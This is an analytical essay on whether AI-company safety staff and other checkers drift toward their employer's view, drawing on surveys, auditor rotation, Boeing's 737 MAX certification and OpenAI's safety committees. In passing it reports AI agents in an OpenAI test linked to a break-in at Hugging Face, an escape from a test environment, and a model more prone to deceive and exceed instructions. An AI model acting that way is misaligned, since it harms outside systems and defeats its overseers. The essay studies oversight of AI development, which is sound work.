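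The critics added that researchers get almost no credit for restraint. One who drops an idea because it might speed up AI, or turns down a job at a company, has no achievement to point to, while a colleague who takes the job gains money and an audience. Over time, this selection effect makes the colleague's views better known, even if neither person's beliefs have drifted.

Others replied that the critics went too far in saying everyone rationalizes. Some people give up far higher pay because they don't want AI to kill them, and one researcher said he had trained himself to treat his attraction to status as a warning sign. A team leader at Anthropic objected mainly on substance. He thought some of his main critic's recommendations went against real scientific progress, and he described what further analysis would help him decide whether to change his work. The critic asked him to stop using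 the word "safe" and to work out which concrete properties of today's models might carry over to much more capable ones.

The two came closest to finding the point their disagreement depends on when they discussed the plan of making each generation of AI safe enough to help with the next. The critic answered that nobody gets a clear signal of how close a model is to taking control, so the plan can seem to be working until it fails. If he is right, ordinary experience inside a company won't correct a belief that has drifted. An engineer who is too optimistic about a bridge sees cracks, but a safety researcher might see a series of successful launches whether or not her optimism was justified. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the feedback isn't quite that poor, since staff do get warnings and evidently take notice of them.

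The critic conceded that he had gained money and prestige from working at OpenAI, and that readers should discount his advice accordingly. He thought the experience had made him better at resisting such pressures but had made most alignment staff there worse at it. His claim about his colleagues is personal testimony, and he had already lost sympathy with their work.

A more general weakness of the charge is that if clever arguments from insiders are a symptom of distortion, no argument an insider gives could count against it. The charge is worth believing only if it makes a prediction that could turn out false.

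### What surveys can and cannot show

Surveys that separate company staff from academics could show whether the two groups judge risk differently. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, went to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI and at nonprofit and university groups, but only 44 answered. That leaves only a few people per employer, so one very worried person could change a group's average by several points.

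The survey by Grace and colleagues is large enough to compare company and university researchers, but most company employees who publish at AI conferences build models rather than check them. Even a large survey of safety staff would have the same weakness as the Dutch questionnaire, because a gap between company and university researchers at a single point in time could be due entirely to people with different views choosing different employers.

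Companies also survey their own staff. Anthropic used a survey of how employees used its models as evidence about automated R&D, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and calibration (how well the answers match reality). The criticism is more worrying for the study of drift because that survey was about what models can do. A company that has trouble getting reliable answers about a tool its staff use every day will have more trouble with questions about catastrophe, especially when an employee suspects that her manager would prefer one answer.

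### Asking the same people twice

A better study would question people before they join a company and again a couple of years later, and ask the same questions of similar people who stayed outside. Both groups might start, for example, by giving a 20% chance of some disaster.

| | Before | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who joined a company | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| Similar people who stayed outside | 20% | 16% | −4 points |
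| Difference between the changes | | | −4 points |

The outsiders' change shows roughly how much two years of public news would have changed anyone's opinion. Subtracting it from the joiners' change leaves four points unexplained. Economists call this method difference-in-differences and often use it when they cannot assign people to groups at random.

Comparing how joiners' and outsiders' views change shows the effect of joining an AI company only if the joiners' views would have changed as much as the outsiders' had they not joined. People who take a job at an AI company may already be losing their fear of AI, so researchers should first survey them well before they apply. People who turned down an offer for reasons such as family or location make a good comparison group. Those who declined because the company frightened them are a worse match, since they may be growing more worried anyway.

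The researchers would also have to keep questioning joiners who later leave, so that attrition does not look like drift.

Sample size is a serious obstacle. If individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 12 points, a study needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies hire that many safety researchers in a year, so the study would have to include several companies or run for a long time.

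Even a well-run study would leave open whether the four points were drift. Real outsiders, unlike the imagined one, have not seen what the joiners saw, and the joiners may have learned something reassuring that they can't share. Private information could also hide drift. If joiners learn something alarming that should raise their estimate to 24%, but they end up at 16%, they have drifted by eight points, yet the table would show no difference between them and the outsiders.

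### Forecasts that come true or don't

Researchers could separate private knowledge from bias by asking insiders and outsiders to predict outcomes that will be known within months, such as whether a company will report another escape from a test environment by June, or whether outside testers will break a new safeguard within 30 days of release. If insiders are less worried because they know more, their predictions should be more accurate than the outsiders'. If their beliefs have drifted, their predictions should understate the risk.

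In a hypothetical set of ten such questions about possible incidents, insiders give each incident a 5% chance and outsiders give each 15%. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Incidents that happen, out of ten | Insiders' score | Outsiders' score |
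|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| One | 0.0925 | 0.0925 |
| Two | 0.1825 | 0.1625 |

Ten questions are far too few for a reliable test. If each incident really had a 5% chance of happening and the incidents were independent, two or more would still happen about 9% of the time, and the insiders would lose even though their estimate was right. A useful test would need many more questions, covering different kinds of incident so that one bad week does not determine all the answers.

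Some of the questions should concern rival companies. An insider who is accurate about rivals but too optimistic about her own employer shows a bias that general optimism can't explain. Zarkesh's account of Anthropic suggests also checking whether insiders are too pessimistic about rivals, since he thought staff had a motive to expect the worst of competitors. Someone outside the company should judge the outcome of each question, because employees may influence whether an incident becomes public.

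Gold's objection also applies here, because short-term forecasts don't directly test a belief about extinction. But they do test the judgments a checker makes at each release, which are the ones the company relies on.

### Hiding the employer

Researchers could also ask safety staff and outsiders to write assessments of the same file of test results, then remove names and employers and have independent experts rate how well each conclusion follows from the evidence. If the experts consistently found the insiders' conclusions more reassuring than the file justified, private information would not explain it, provided the file contained everything the writers were supposed to use. Experts may still recognize a company's style or vocabulary, so researchers should also ask them to guess each writer's employer. If they guess much better than chance, the study has failed to hide where the writers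 work.

The same idea would work in an experiment similar to the one with the auditors. Safety staff at two companies could read the same report on a fictional model, with a random half of each group told that their own company built the model and the rest told that the other company did. If people approved the release more often when they thought the model was their employer's, neither confidential knowledge nor a difference in standards could explain it, because both halves would have read the same report. This would measure favouritism at only one point in time. To find out whether favouritism grows the longer people work at a company, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the same people, using a new fictional model each time.

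## Are red teams and review boards better protected than safety teams?

Red teams and review boards are better protected than safety teams when they have real separation from the people they check, such as a duty to attack the product, outside members, or a separate reporting line. These features can help a checker keep an independent view, but they are little use to one who sees the danger and cannot stop it, which was the problem in several of the best-documented failures.

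### A job that rewards finding fault

The Catholic Church long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. Many armed forces now have a formal equivalent in their red teams, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Friendly Fire* (2015).

Assigning someone to oppose a plan makes it easier for them to object. A safety researcher who opposes a launch is holding up her colleagues, whereas a red teamer who breaks the new filters has done what the company asked. The assignment also changes what the red teamer hopes to find. In the lawsuit and company-sale experiments, people on different sides read the same evidence but reached different private estimates. A red team uses that bias by giving someone a reason to want the safeguard to fail.

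A red teamer's job protects against belief drift only if it rewards finding faults. A red teamer whose bonus depends on the launch, or whose manager counts completed exercises instead of faults found, has less reason to hope that the filters break. The protection is also limited to the assigned question. Someone whose task is to break a filter has no duty to ask whether the company should train the next model, and may come to share colleagues' views on that question like anyone else.

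### Pretended and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether assigned opposition makes other people think as hard as real opposition does. In an experiment that Spirituality & Health (2018) describes, each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments from three other people. The experimenters had written them all in advance. Two of the three people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, and others knew the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases.

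Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held.

One weakness of this experiment was that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate himself believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one known to believe the position he argued, one known to reject it, and one whose opinion was unknown. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. The sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates.

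The comparison with the devil's advocate who believed his own argument is the most informative, because he held the same opinion as the sincere dissenter. Being assigned the role seems, on its own, to have weakened his effect. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview published by Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth explained that sincere disagreement stimulates people's own thinking and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. A product manager at an AI company could likewise dismiss a red team's warning by telling himself that raising alarms is the red team's job.

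These experiments measured how dissent affects the people who hear it. They provide no evidence about whether the dissenter's own beliefs drift.

Formal opposition may still be worth having. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions than groups that used dialectic inquiry, which sets two opposing plans against each other, but they also took longer. Both methods assign people to disagree, so the study doesn't show how either compares with sincere dissent.

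A red team also has an advantage over a devil's advocate, who can only argue, because it can demonstrate a failure. If a red teamer gets a model to give instructions for making a weapon, those instructions exist whether or not she believes the model is dangerous. Her sincerity matters more when she judges how serious the failure is.

An organization could try to get sincere dissent by choosing reviewers who already disagree with it. The CIA did something like this in 1976, when it let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, use the agency's secret material to write a competing estimate of Soviet strategic aims. The organizers deliberately picked people who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA's analysts did. Team B expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. The panel had not come to share the CIA's views,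 but its conclusion owed a lot to how its members were chosen. An AI company that invited only its most alarmed critics to review a model would have the same problem, and a manager who disliked their conclusion could blame the choice of reviewers.

### How red teams lose their influence or their distance

Micah Zenko interviewed more than 200 people for *Red Team*, his Council on Foreign Relations book on red teams in the military, intelligence agencies and business. In a talk about the book, he described two opposite mistakes in where organizations place these teams. A team can be too isolated. A Marine Corps red teamer told him that his unit had been like the kids' table, in a separate building where few people listened. But a team that works too closely with its host, Zenko said, becomes "captured by the institutional culture" and starts trying to carry out the mission.

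Only the second mistake involves belief drift. Zenko's best example of a failed red team shows the first. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a red team to smuggle dummy weapons past airport security. In the mid-1990s the team got through wherever it tried and reported this to its superiors. The FAA could respond only with a letter or a small fine, which arbitration usually reduced to almost nothing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the team's leader, Bogdan Dzakovic, became a whistleblower, and the federal office that handles such complaints agreed with him. Zenko is not sure that acting on the reports would have prevented the attacks. The red team's beliefs stayed accurate for years, but the people above it did very little in response.

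Red teams can also lose their independent thinkers. Zenko said that officers who think differently tend to leave or be passed over for promotion unless a senior sponsor protects them. He cited an Army survey in which colonels about to become generals were much less open to new ideas than the American public. A single survey can't show whether the Army promotes less open officers or officers become less open during their careers.

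Zenko thinks most of those who stay keep quiet because they consider objecting pointless, and fewer because they fear retaliation. If he is right, protecting red teamers from punishment would solve only part of the problem. They would also need to see a manager change something because of their findings.

An organization's ability to replace its dissenters depends partly on whether it can train new ones. The Army ran red-team courses at Fort Leavenworth. According to a review from NDU Press, Zenko praises this teaching but also describes the best red teamers as born mavericks. War on the Rocks published a proposal to train all military planners to test assumptions themselves instead of relying on specialists. That would spread the skill more widely, but planners would be questioning their own plans without a separate role to protect them from wanting those plans to succeed.

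### Research ethics boards, which can say no

Medical research has stronger review boards. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most studies on human subjects before they start. Federal rules require the board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. If the board rejects a study, the institution's managers cannot overrule it. So when such a board fails, a lack of formal power is unlikely to be the reason.

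Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed review board members at 100 American academic institutions for a 2006 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 574 who replied, 36% had had at least one financial relationship with industry in the previous year, such as consulting or research funding. About 15% said their board had reviewed a study sponsored by a company they had ties with or by one of its competitors. Of these members, 58% always disclosed the tie to the board and 23% never did. About a third of them voted on such studies at least some of the time.

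These ties weaken independence in appearance. The survey didn't compare members' votes with those of people without ties, so we can't use it to estimate how much the ties changed anyone's judgment. Eighty-six percent of respondents had never thought that a colleague's industry ties had improperly affected a decision, but that is weak reassurance given how badly the agents in the company-sale experiment judged their own bias.

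In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the boards. Its investigators made up a medical device company and a scar-reducing gel that surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation. They sent a proposed study of the gel to three commercial review boards, which earn fees from the companies whose studies they review. Two boards rejected it as too risky. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it unanimously.

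The client didn't exist, so attachment to it could not have caused the approval. The members of Coast, which later closed, may have read carelessly, wanted the fee, or grown used to assuming that sponsors know what they are doing. Only the last would be belief drift, and the test could not distinguish it from the others. The two rejections show that a board that depends on fees can still refuse a study. But a rejected company can often take its study to another board, so the most lenient board may end up deciding.

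### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is probably the best-documented case of employees checking their own company on the public's behalf. The FAA has long relied on people in industry to inspect designs because it could never hire enough engineers to do everything itself. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company runs a unit of its own employees who check that designs comply with safety rules and approve them in the FAA's name. Engineers with delegated authority had previously dealt more directly with the FAA's technical staff, but now they worked through a unit that Boeing managed. The unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

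These employees had a legal duty to represent the regulator, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. Very little besides their task separated them from the engineers they checked.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, and the pilots could not recover. The crashes killed 346 people.

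In a Boeing survey from November 2016, when certification of the aircraft was well under way, 39% of the responding employees with delegated authority said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey later reached the US House transportation committee.

These answers are evidence of conflict and of reasons for self-silencing, but not of drift, since people who feel pressed to approve something usually still have doubts about it. An employee who had come to share her managers' view of the schedule might have felt no pressure. The other 61% could therefore include people nobody had pressed, people who resisted easily, and people who had stopped noticing the pressure. A company that used such a survey to monitor its checkers could see the share reporting pressure fall as their beliefs drifted.

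The official inquiries agreed on much of what went wrong but disagreed about delegation itself:

- An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had too little awareness of how MCAS worked. It found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on members of the delegated unit.
- An advisory committee to the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was sound overall, though it recommended improvements.
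- The House committee concluded in September 2020 that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest. It documented cases in which employees with delegated authority failed to tell the FAA important facts, including some in which they had raised the concern inside Boeing.
- The transportation department's inspector general found in February 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash, and that its oversight did not do enough to ensure the unit's independence.

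The House committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA this finding. Boeing's safety case assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds.

Most of this record concerns information and power rather than belief drift. Some employees saw a problem, told their managers and stopped there. The committee also described disputes over other aircraft in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected, so a warning that reached the regulator might not have been enough. The assumption about pilots' reactions is a better candidate for drift. Engineers who worked for years on an aircraft that Boeing wanted to sell as needing little new training had an incentive to believe that ordinary pilots would cope. But the four-second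 figure came from existing regulatory guidance, and many people outside Boeing accepted it too, so the evidence is also consistent with an honest mistake.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA a say in who joins such units and made it illegal for company supervisors to interfere with them. In 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganization had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

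### Ethics staff who learn the company's language

Ethics staff at technology companies often have no veto and no legal duty to an outside body. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed such staff in Silicon Valley for *Owning Ethics* (2019). They describe three assumptions that shape the work: talented engineers can sort out ethical problems themselves, better technology will fix most of these problems, and ethical practice has to fit what the market rewards. The staff worked within these assumptions even when trying to challenge them. A concern about harm to a group of users might become a proposal for a checklist or a software tool, because companies already have ways to adopt those.

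Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues found something similar when they interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development (*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 2023). Product teams cared about launch dates, and companies rewarded measurable results, which ethical improvements seldom produced. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that the ethics workers relied on. Workers with little authority had to persuade one team at a time and took personal risks when they raised a problem.

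Recasting a concern in the company's terms can be good tactics. An ethics worker may get a feature fixed by telling a product manager that it will embarrass the company, where an appeal to justice might fail. At that point only her language has changed. But after five years of arguing from reputation, she may start to see reputation as the real issue. One test would be to ask her, in confidence, about a serious harm that outsiders would never trace to the company. If she no longer thinks it worth raising, her standard has probably changed. Interviews at one point in time mostly can't show such a change, and both studies document weak authority much more clearly than altered belief.

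### OpenAI's advisory group and its board committee

OpenAI has one review body that is barely separate from management and another with considerable formal independence. The leadership appoints the first, the Safety Advisory Group, and can act without waiting for its advice. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendations. Its chair settles internal disagreements, and the company expects that role to rotate. In May 2026, OpenAI still referred readers to these rules for how it governs releases.

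One-year terms could limit drift by bringing in new people, though a new member who already works for OpenAI may share its outlook from the start. The group could only advise, even if all its members kept thinking independently.

The group also depends on staff who prepare the evidence, and it is unclear how OpenAI now organizes them. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in late July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin worried that no single team would have a complete view. In August the company also began rewriting the framework itself, after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability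 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has become more independent since it was created. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations, and Sam Altman was one of its leaders (OpenAI, 2024). That September, Altman left the committee, and it gained the power to delay launches (Fortune, 2024). Zico Kolter became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer.

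OpenAI restructured in October 2025 into a for-profit company under a nonprofit foundation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions. The committee stayed with the nonprofit. According to Delaware News (2025), it can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The advisory group has much weaker powers.

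The members are less separate from the company than these powers suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit only on the nonprofit's board and attend the company's board meetings as an observer, while the other three members sat on both boards. The Delaware conditions require company directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety. That legal duty is sensible, but in laboratory experiments, people paid to judge impartially still leaned toward their own side.

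The OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee in September 2026. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. His technical knowledge should make it harder for management to mislead the committee, and he has long taken catastrophic risk seriously. He may still have old loyalties to the company, though he left five years ago. The appointment also limits his work advising the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will now stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

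Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, treats this as encouraging but notes that outsiders don't know when or why the delays happened. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for what management will readily accept.

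Not For Private Gain's larger concern is whether the committee has the capacity to oversee the company. All of its members are part-time, and the group found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them. The Hugging Face break-in shows why this matters. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, during testing and before any release. Outsiders don't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If nobody had, its members could not have acted on them, even with excellent judgment and full power to intervene.

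OpenAI's decision in late September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that its internal checks can work. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain said it had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Someone inside the company evidently produced unwelcome results, and management acted on them. But the scores were bad, and the public was watching closely after the break-in. Drift would do more damage when results are ambiguous and few people are paying attention. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

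### Similar bodies at other companies

The senior managers and directors on Google's AGI Futures Council have few obvious reasons to see risk differently from the rest of the leadership. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more like OpenAI's board committee, because its trustees come from outside the company.

A board can also consist almost entirely of outsiders and have no power. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board of academics, lawyers and former police officials. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project.

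The majority still thought independently after years of meetings with the company. Its vote didn't stop the announcement, but its public resignation apparently influenced what happened next. The members were able to resign because they had careers elsewhere, whereas staff on OpenAI's advisory group would have to give up or rebuild their careers if they resigned.

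## Does rotating the people who check reduce their bias?

Rotation means moving a checker off an assignment after a fixed time. The renewable one-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are a mild version. Studies of loan officers and auditors suggest that rotation can change what checkers report, especially just before they hand over an assignment. There is much less evidence that it changes what they believe. A company that only moves safety staff between its own teams would probably lose much of the benefit.

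### The trade-off

A checker who stays too long may grow lenient, while a new one will miss things that a more experienced checker would catch. A simple model shows how long a term should be if both are true.

Suppose a checker arrives without bias, and her bias then grows by b points a year. Over a term of T years it averages bT/2. She also starts with an error of k points because she doesn't know the system yet. This error shrinks as she learns, and after a learning time of τ years about 37% of it remains. Her average error over the whole term is:

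average error = bT/2 + kτ(1 − e^(−T/τ))/T

With b = 2, k = 10 and τ = 1, the best term is about 2.8 years. In a one-year term, bias adds 1.0 on average and inexperience adds 6.3, for a total of 7.3. In a three-year term, the two parts are almost equal and the total is 6.2. In a five-year term, bias adds 5.0 and inexperience adds 2.0, so the total rises to 7.0.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured b for safety staff. The best term depends heavily on it:

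| Length of term | Bias grows 2 a year | Bias grows 1 a year | Bias grows 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 3 years | 6.2 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 5 years | 7.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 7 years | 8.4 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 years | 11.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Best term | 2.8 years | 4.3 years | 6.3 years |

If drift is slow, term limits from five to ten years give nearly the same result. If drift is fast, a ten-year term is much worse than a three-year one. Very short terms do badly in every column because the checker spends most of her time learning.

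The model assumes that a successor starts with no bias, and it leaves out any effect of rotation on the person about to leave.

### How a successor changes what people report

Rotation could reduce bias because a newcomer did not approve the earlier decisions and so has no need to defend them. In moral seduction theory, the auditor's successor would inherit the problem without the auditor's motive to ignore it.

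Rotation could also reduce bias before anyone changes posts, because a checker who knows that someone else will soon read her files has a reason to put them in order.

The best evidence for this effect comes from a multinational bank in Argentina, which Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) studied in *Information and incentives inside the firm*. The bank's policy recommended that no loan officer stay with a business borrower for more than three years. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and also rated its risk every month, from 1 (safest) to 5, so she was reporting on loans she had helped to make.

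The 2008 working version covers 100 officers and 1,248 firms. Most of the firms also borrowed from other banks, and a public registry recorded those banks' ratings of them. The researchers could therefore compare an officer's rating of a firm with other banks' ratings of it in the same month.

During the first two years with a borrower, officers became more optimistic than the other banks, and their ratings became less informative. At the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a handover was close, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

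The pattern also appeared when the bank did not replace the officer during the third year, so the prospect of a successor was enough to produce it. A second risk rating, which a computer calculated without the officer's discretion, showed no such change, which makes it unlikely that the firms themselves had changed.

Officers had a good reason to delay bad news. One who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. But if she left the problem for her successor to expose, the harm to her career was two to four times as large. A successor who reported the problem within six months suffered no harm.

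Hertzberg and colleagues explain this with a model in which the bank is trying to work out how skilled each officer is. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic. Half of all officers are skilled. A skilled officer makes a sound loan 70% of the time and an unskilled one 30%. If the loan is bad, a skilled officer notices 65% of the time and an unskilled one 35%. The bank expects officers to report any trouble they notice, and draws these conclusions:

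| What the bank sees | Chance that the officer is skilled |
|---|---|
| She reports the trouble herself | 44% |
| She reports nothing and has no successor | 52% |
| She reports nothing and a successor finds the trouble | 19% |
| She reports nothing and a successor finds nothing | 59% |

Without a successor, her reputation is better if she stays silent about the trouble (52%) than if she reports it (44%). When a successor takes over and finds the trouble half the time, the average for silence falls to 39%, so she does better by reporting it.

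On this explanation, the officers knew the bad news and held it back, which is closer to self-silencing than to belief drift. The sudden improvement supports this, because an officer who sincerely believed that all her borrowers were sound would not have known which ones to downgrade. But the coming handover may also have made some officers look harder and reason more carefully, as people did in Tetlock's experiments when they expected to have to justify their judgments. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the bank's records.

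*Costs of Job Rotation* (2021), another study of loan officers, found that rotation hurt performance when lending relied on soft information, meaning impressions that nobody else can verify. When such a loan goes wrong, the bank cannot tell whether to blame the officer who left or the one who took over, so both have less reason to make an effort. Much of what a safety researcher knows about a model is also soft information. If a safeguard fails two months after a handover, the researcher who left and her successor can each blame the other.

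### Rotating the audit partner

Many countries require the partner in charge of a company's audit to hand it over to another partner after some years, while the audit firm stays. In the United States, the lead partner must leave the audit after five years and stay away for another five.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied audit adjustments in China in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014). Audit adjustments are corrections an auditor requires before a company publishes its accounts, so they show more directly than most measures whether the auditor stood up to the client. Mandatory rotation was associated with better audits around the handover. Departing partners required more corrections in their last year, as did new partners in their first.

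The first increase is consistent with the departing partner expecting a successor, and the second with the new partner bringing a fresh view. The departing partner also had less to lose by annoying a client she was about to leave, which would make her stricter without changing what she believed.

Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, followed 273 listed companies in China and found that audits improved for three years after a rotation. The gain was largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. Rotation did not improve audits where legal institutions were stronger or a few large audit firms dominated the market.

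This may help explain why the largest American study found so little. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) uses confidential data from the US audit regulator on the six largest audit firms it covered. The 2017 working version includes 3,333 clients and 3,852 changes of partner between 2008 and 2014, of which 62% were mandatory. The study uses many measures of audit quality, including later corrections to the accounts and faults that inspectors found. On average, audits did not get worse over a partner's five years and did not clearly improve when a new partner arrived.

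The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a rotation, as would be expected if some new partners found old mistakes.

The study was large enough to detect small declines, so drift within five years was probably slight for the average American partner. But it can't show what would happen without rotation, because every partner was subject to the rule. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline. American auditors also face regular inspections and expensive lawsuits, which give partners reasons to avoid leniency besides the prospect of a successor seeing their work.

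The effect of inexperience was easier to see. New partners and their teams worked more hours in the first year, and the hours then fell. For large, complex clients, the incoming partner seems to have shadowed the outgoing one in advance, so the extra hours came before the handover. In the model above, shadowing lowers k, the newcomer's initial error, so shorter terms add less error. It also gives the outgoing partner a chance to pass on her opinion of the client along with her knowledge.

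The study also found that some partners left before their five years were up without an explanation such as retirement or promotion, and that their audits had more faults than usual in the year before they left. Audit firms were apparently removing some partners for poor work. Anyone who compared audits before and after these departures would therefore mistake the effect of replacing a weak auditor for the benefit of a new perspective.

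Time away from a client may not end an auditor's attachment to it. China lets an audit partner return to a client after two years. According to *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, companies that had just faced larger corrections were more likely to get their former partner back, and returning partners tended to treat these clients more favourably.

### Rotating the whole audit firm

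A new audit partner still works for the firm that approved last year's accounts, and may not want to embarrass it. Replacing the firm removes that motive but loses far more knowledge than replacing only the partner.

Italy introduced compulsory rotation of audit firms in 1975. For many years, a firm could audit a listed company for at most three consecutive three-year terms. Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016) that auditors were more cautious in the last term than in the first two. If auditors had simply grown more attached to the client over time, they should have been most lenient in the last term. Firms in that term could no longer win a renewal, so their incentives probably mattered more than their attachment.

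Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues studied the drawbacks of rotation in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015). A new audit firm worked about a sixth more hours than usual in its first year and charged about a sixth less, but later recovered the money through higher fees. Audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years.

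In 1988 Spain limited audit firms to nine years with a client, but it repealed the rule in 1995, before any firm had to leave. In *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?* (2009), Emiliano Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues compared how willing auditors were to warn that a struggling client might fail, while the rule existed and after its repeal. They found no evidence that the rule had made auditors more willing. However, a distant handover that may never happen is a weak threat, and the Argentine officers changed their ratings only when their own handover was close.

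Since 2016 the European Union has required banks, insurers and listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The rule took effect alongside limits on the consulting work that auditors may sell to their clients, so any improvement since 2016 could have come from either.

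The United States twice considered requiring companies to change audit firms. After the Enron scandal, Congress required partner rotation but asked GAO to study firm rotation before deciding on it. In 2003 GAO concluded that firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, given the cost and the loss of knowledge about the client. Most large audit firms expected it to raise the cost of a first-year audit by more than 20%. The audit regulator reopened the question in 2011, and companies and audit firms objected strongly. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the regulator from requiring firm rotation. The Senate never passed the bill, but the regulator dropped the idea the following year.

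The objectors had an obvious interest in the outcome, but some evidence supports the concern about lost knowledge. Gipper and colleagues' data include 431 changes of audit firm, and official inspectors were more likely to report a fault in the first year after a change. Most of those companies had chosen to switch firms, sometimes because they were already in trouble, so the new firm's inexperience may not be the only cause of the faults.

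### Inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. These resident inspectors see the same managers and operators every day, and the NRC worried from the start that the inspectors would lose their objectivity. According to a 2022 NRC fact sheet, the agency discourages them from attending social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff.

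The NRC also limits how long they can stay, but it has raised the limit three times:

| Year of decision | Maximum stay | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Recruitment problems, and no sign that objectivity had suffered |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty in filling posts |

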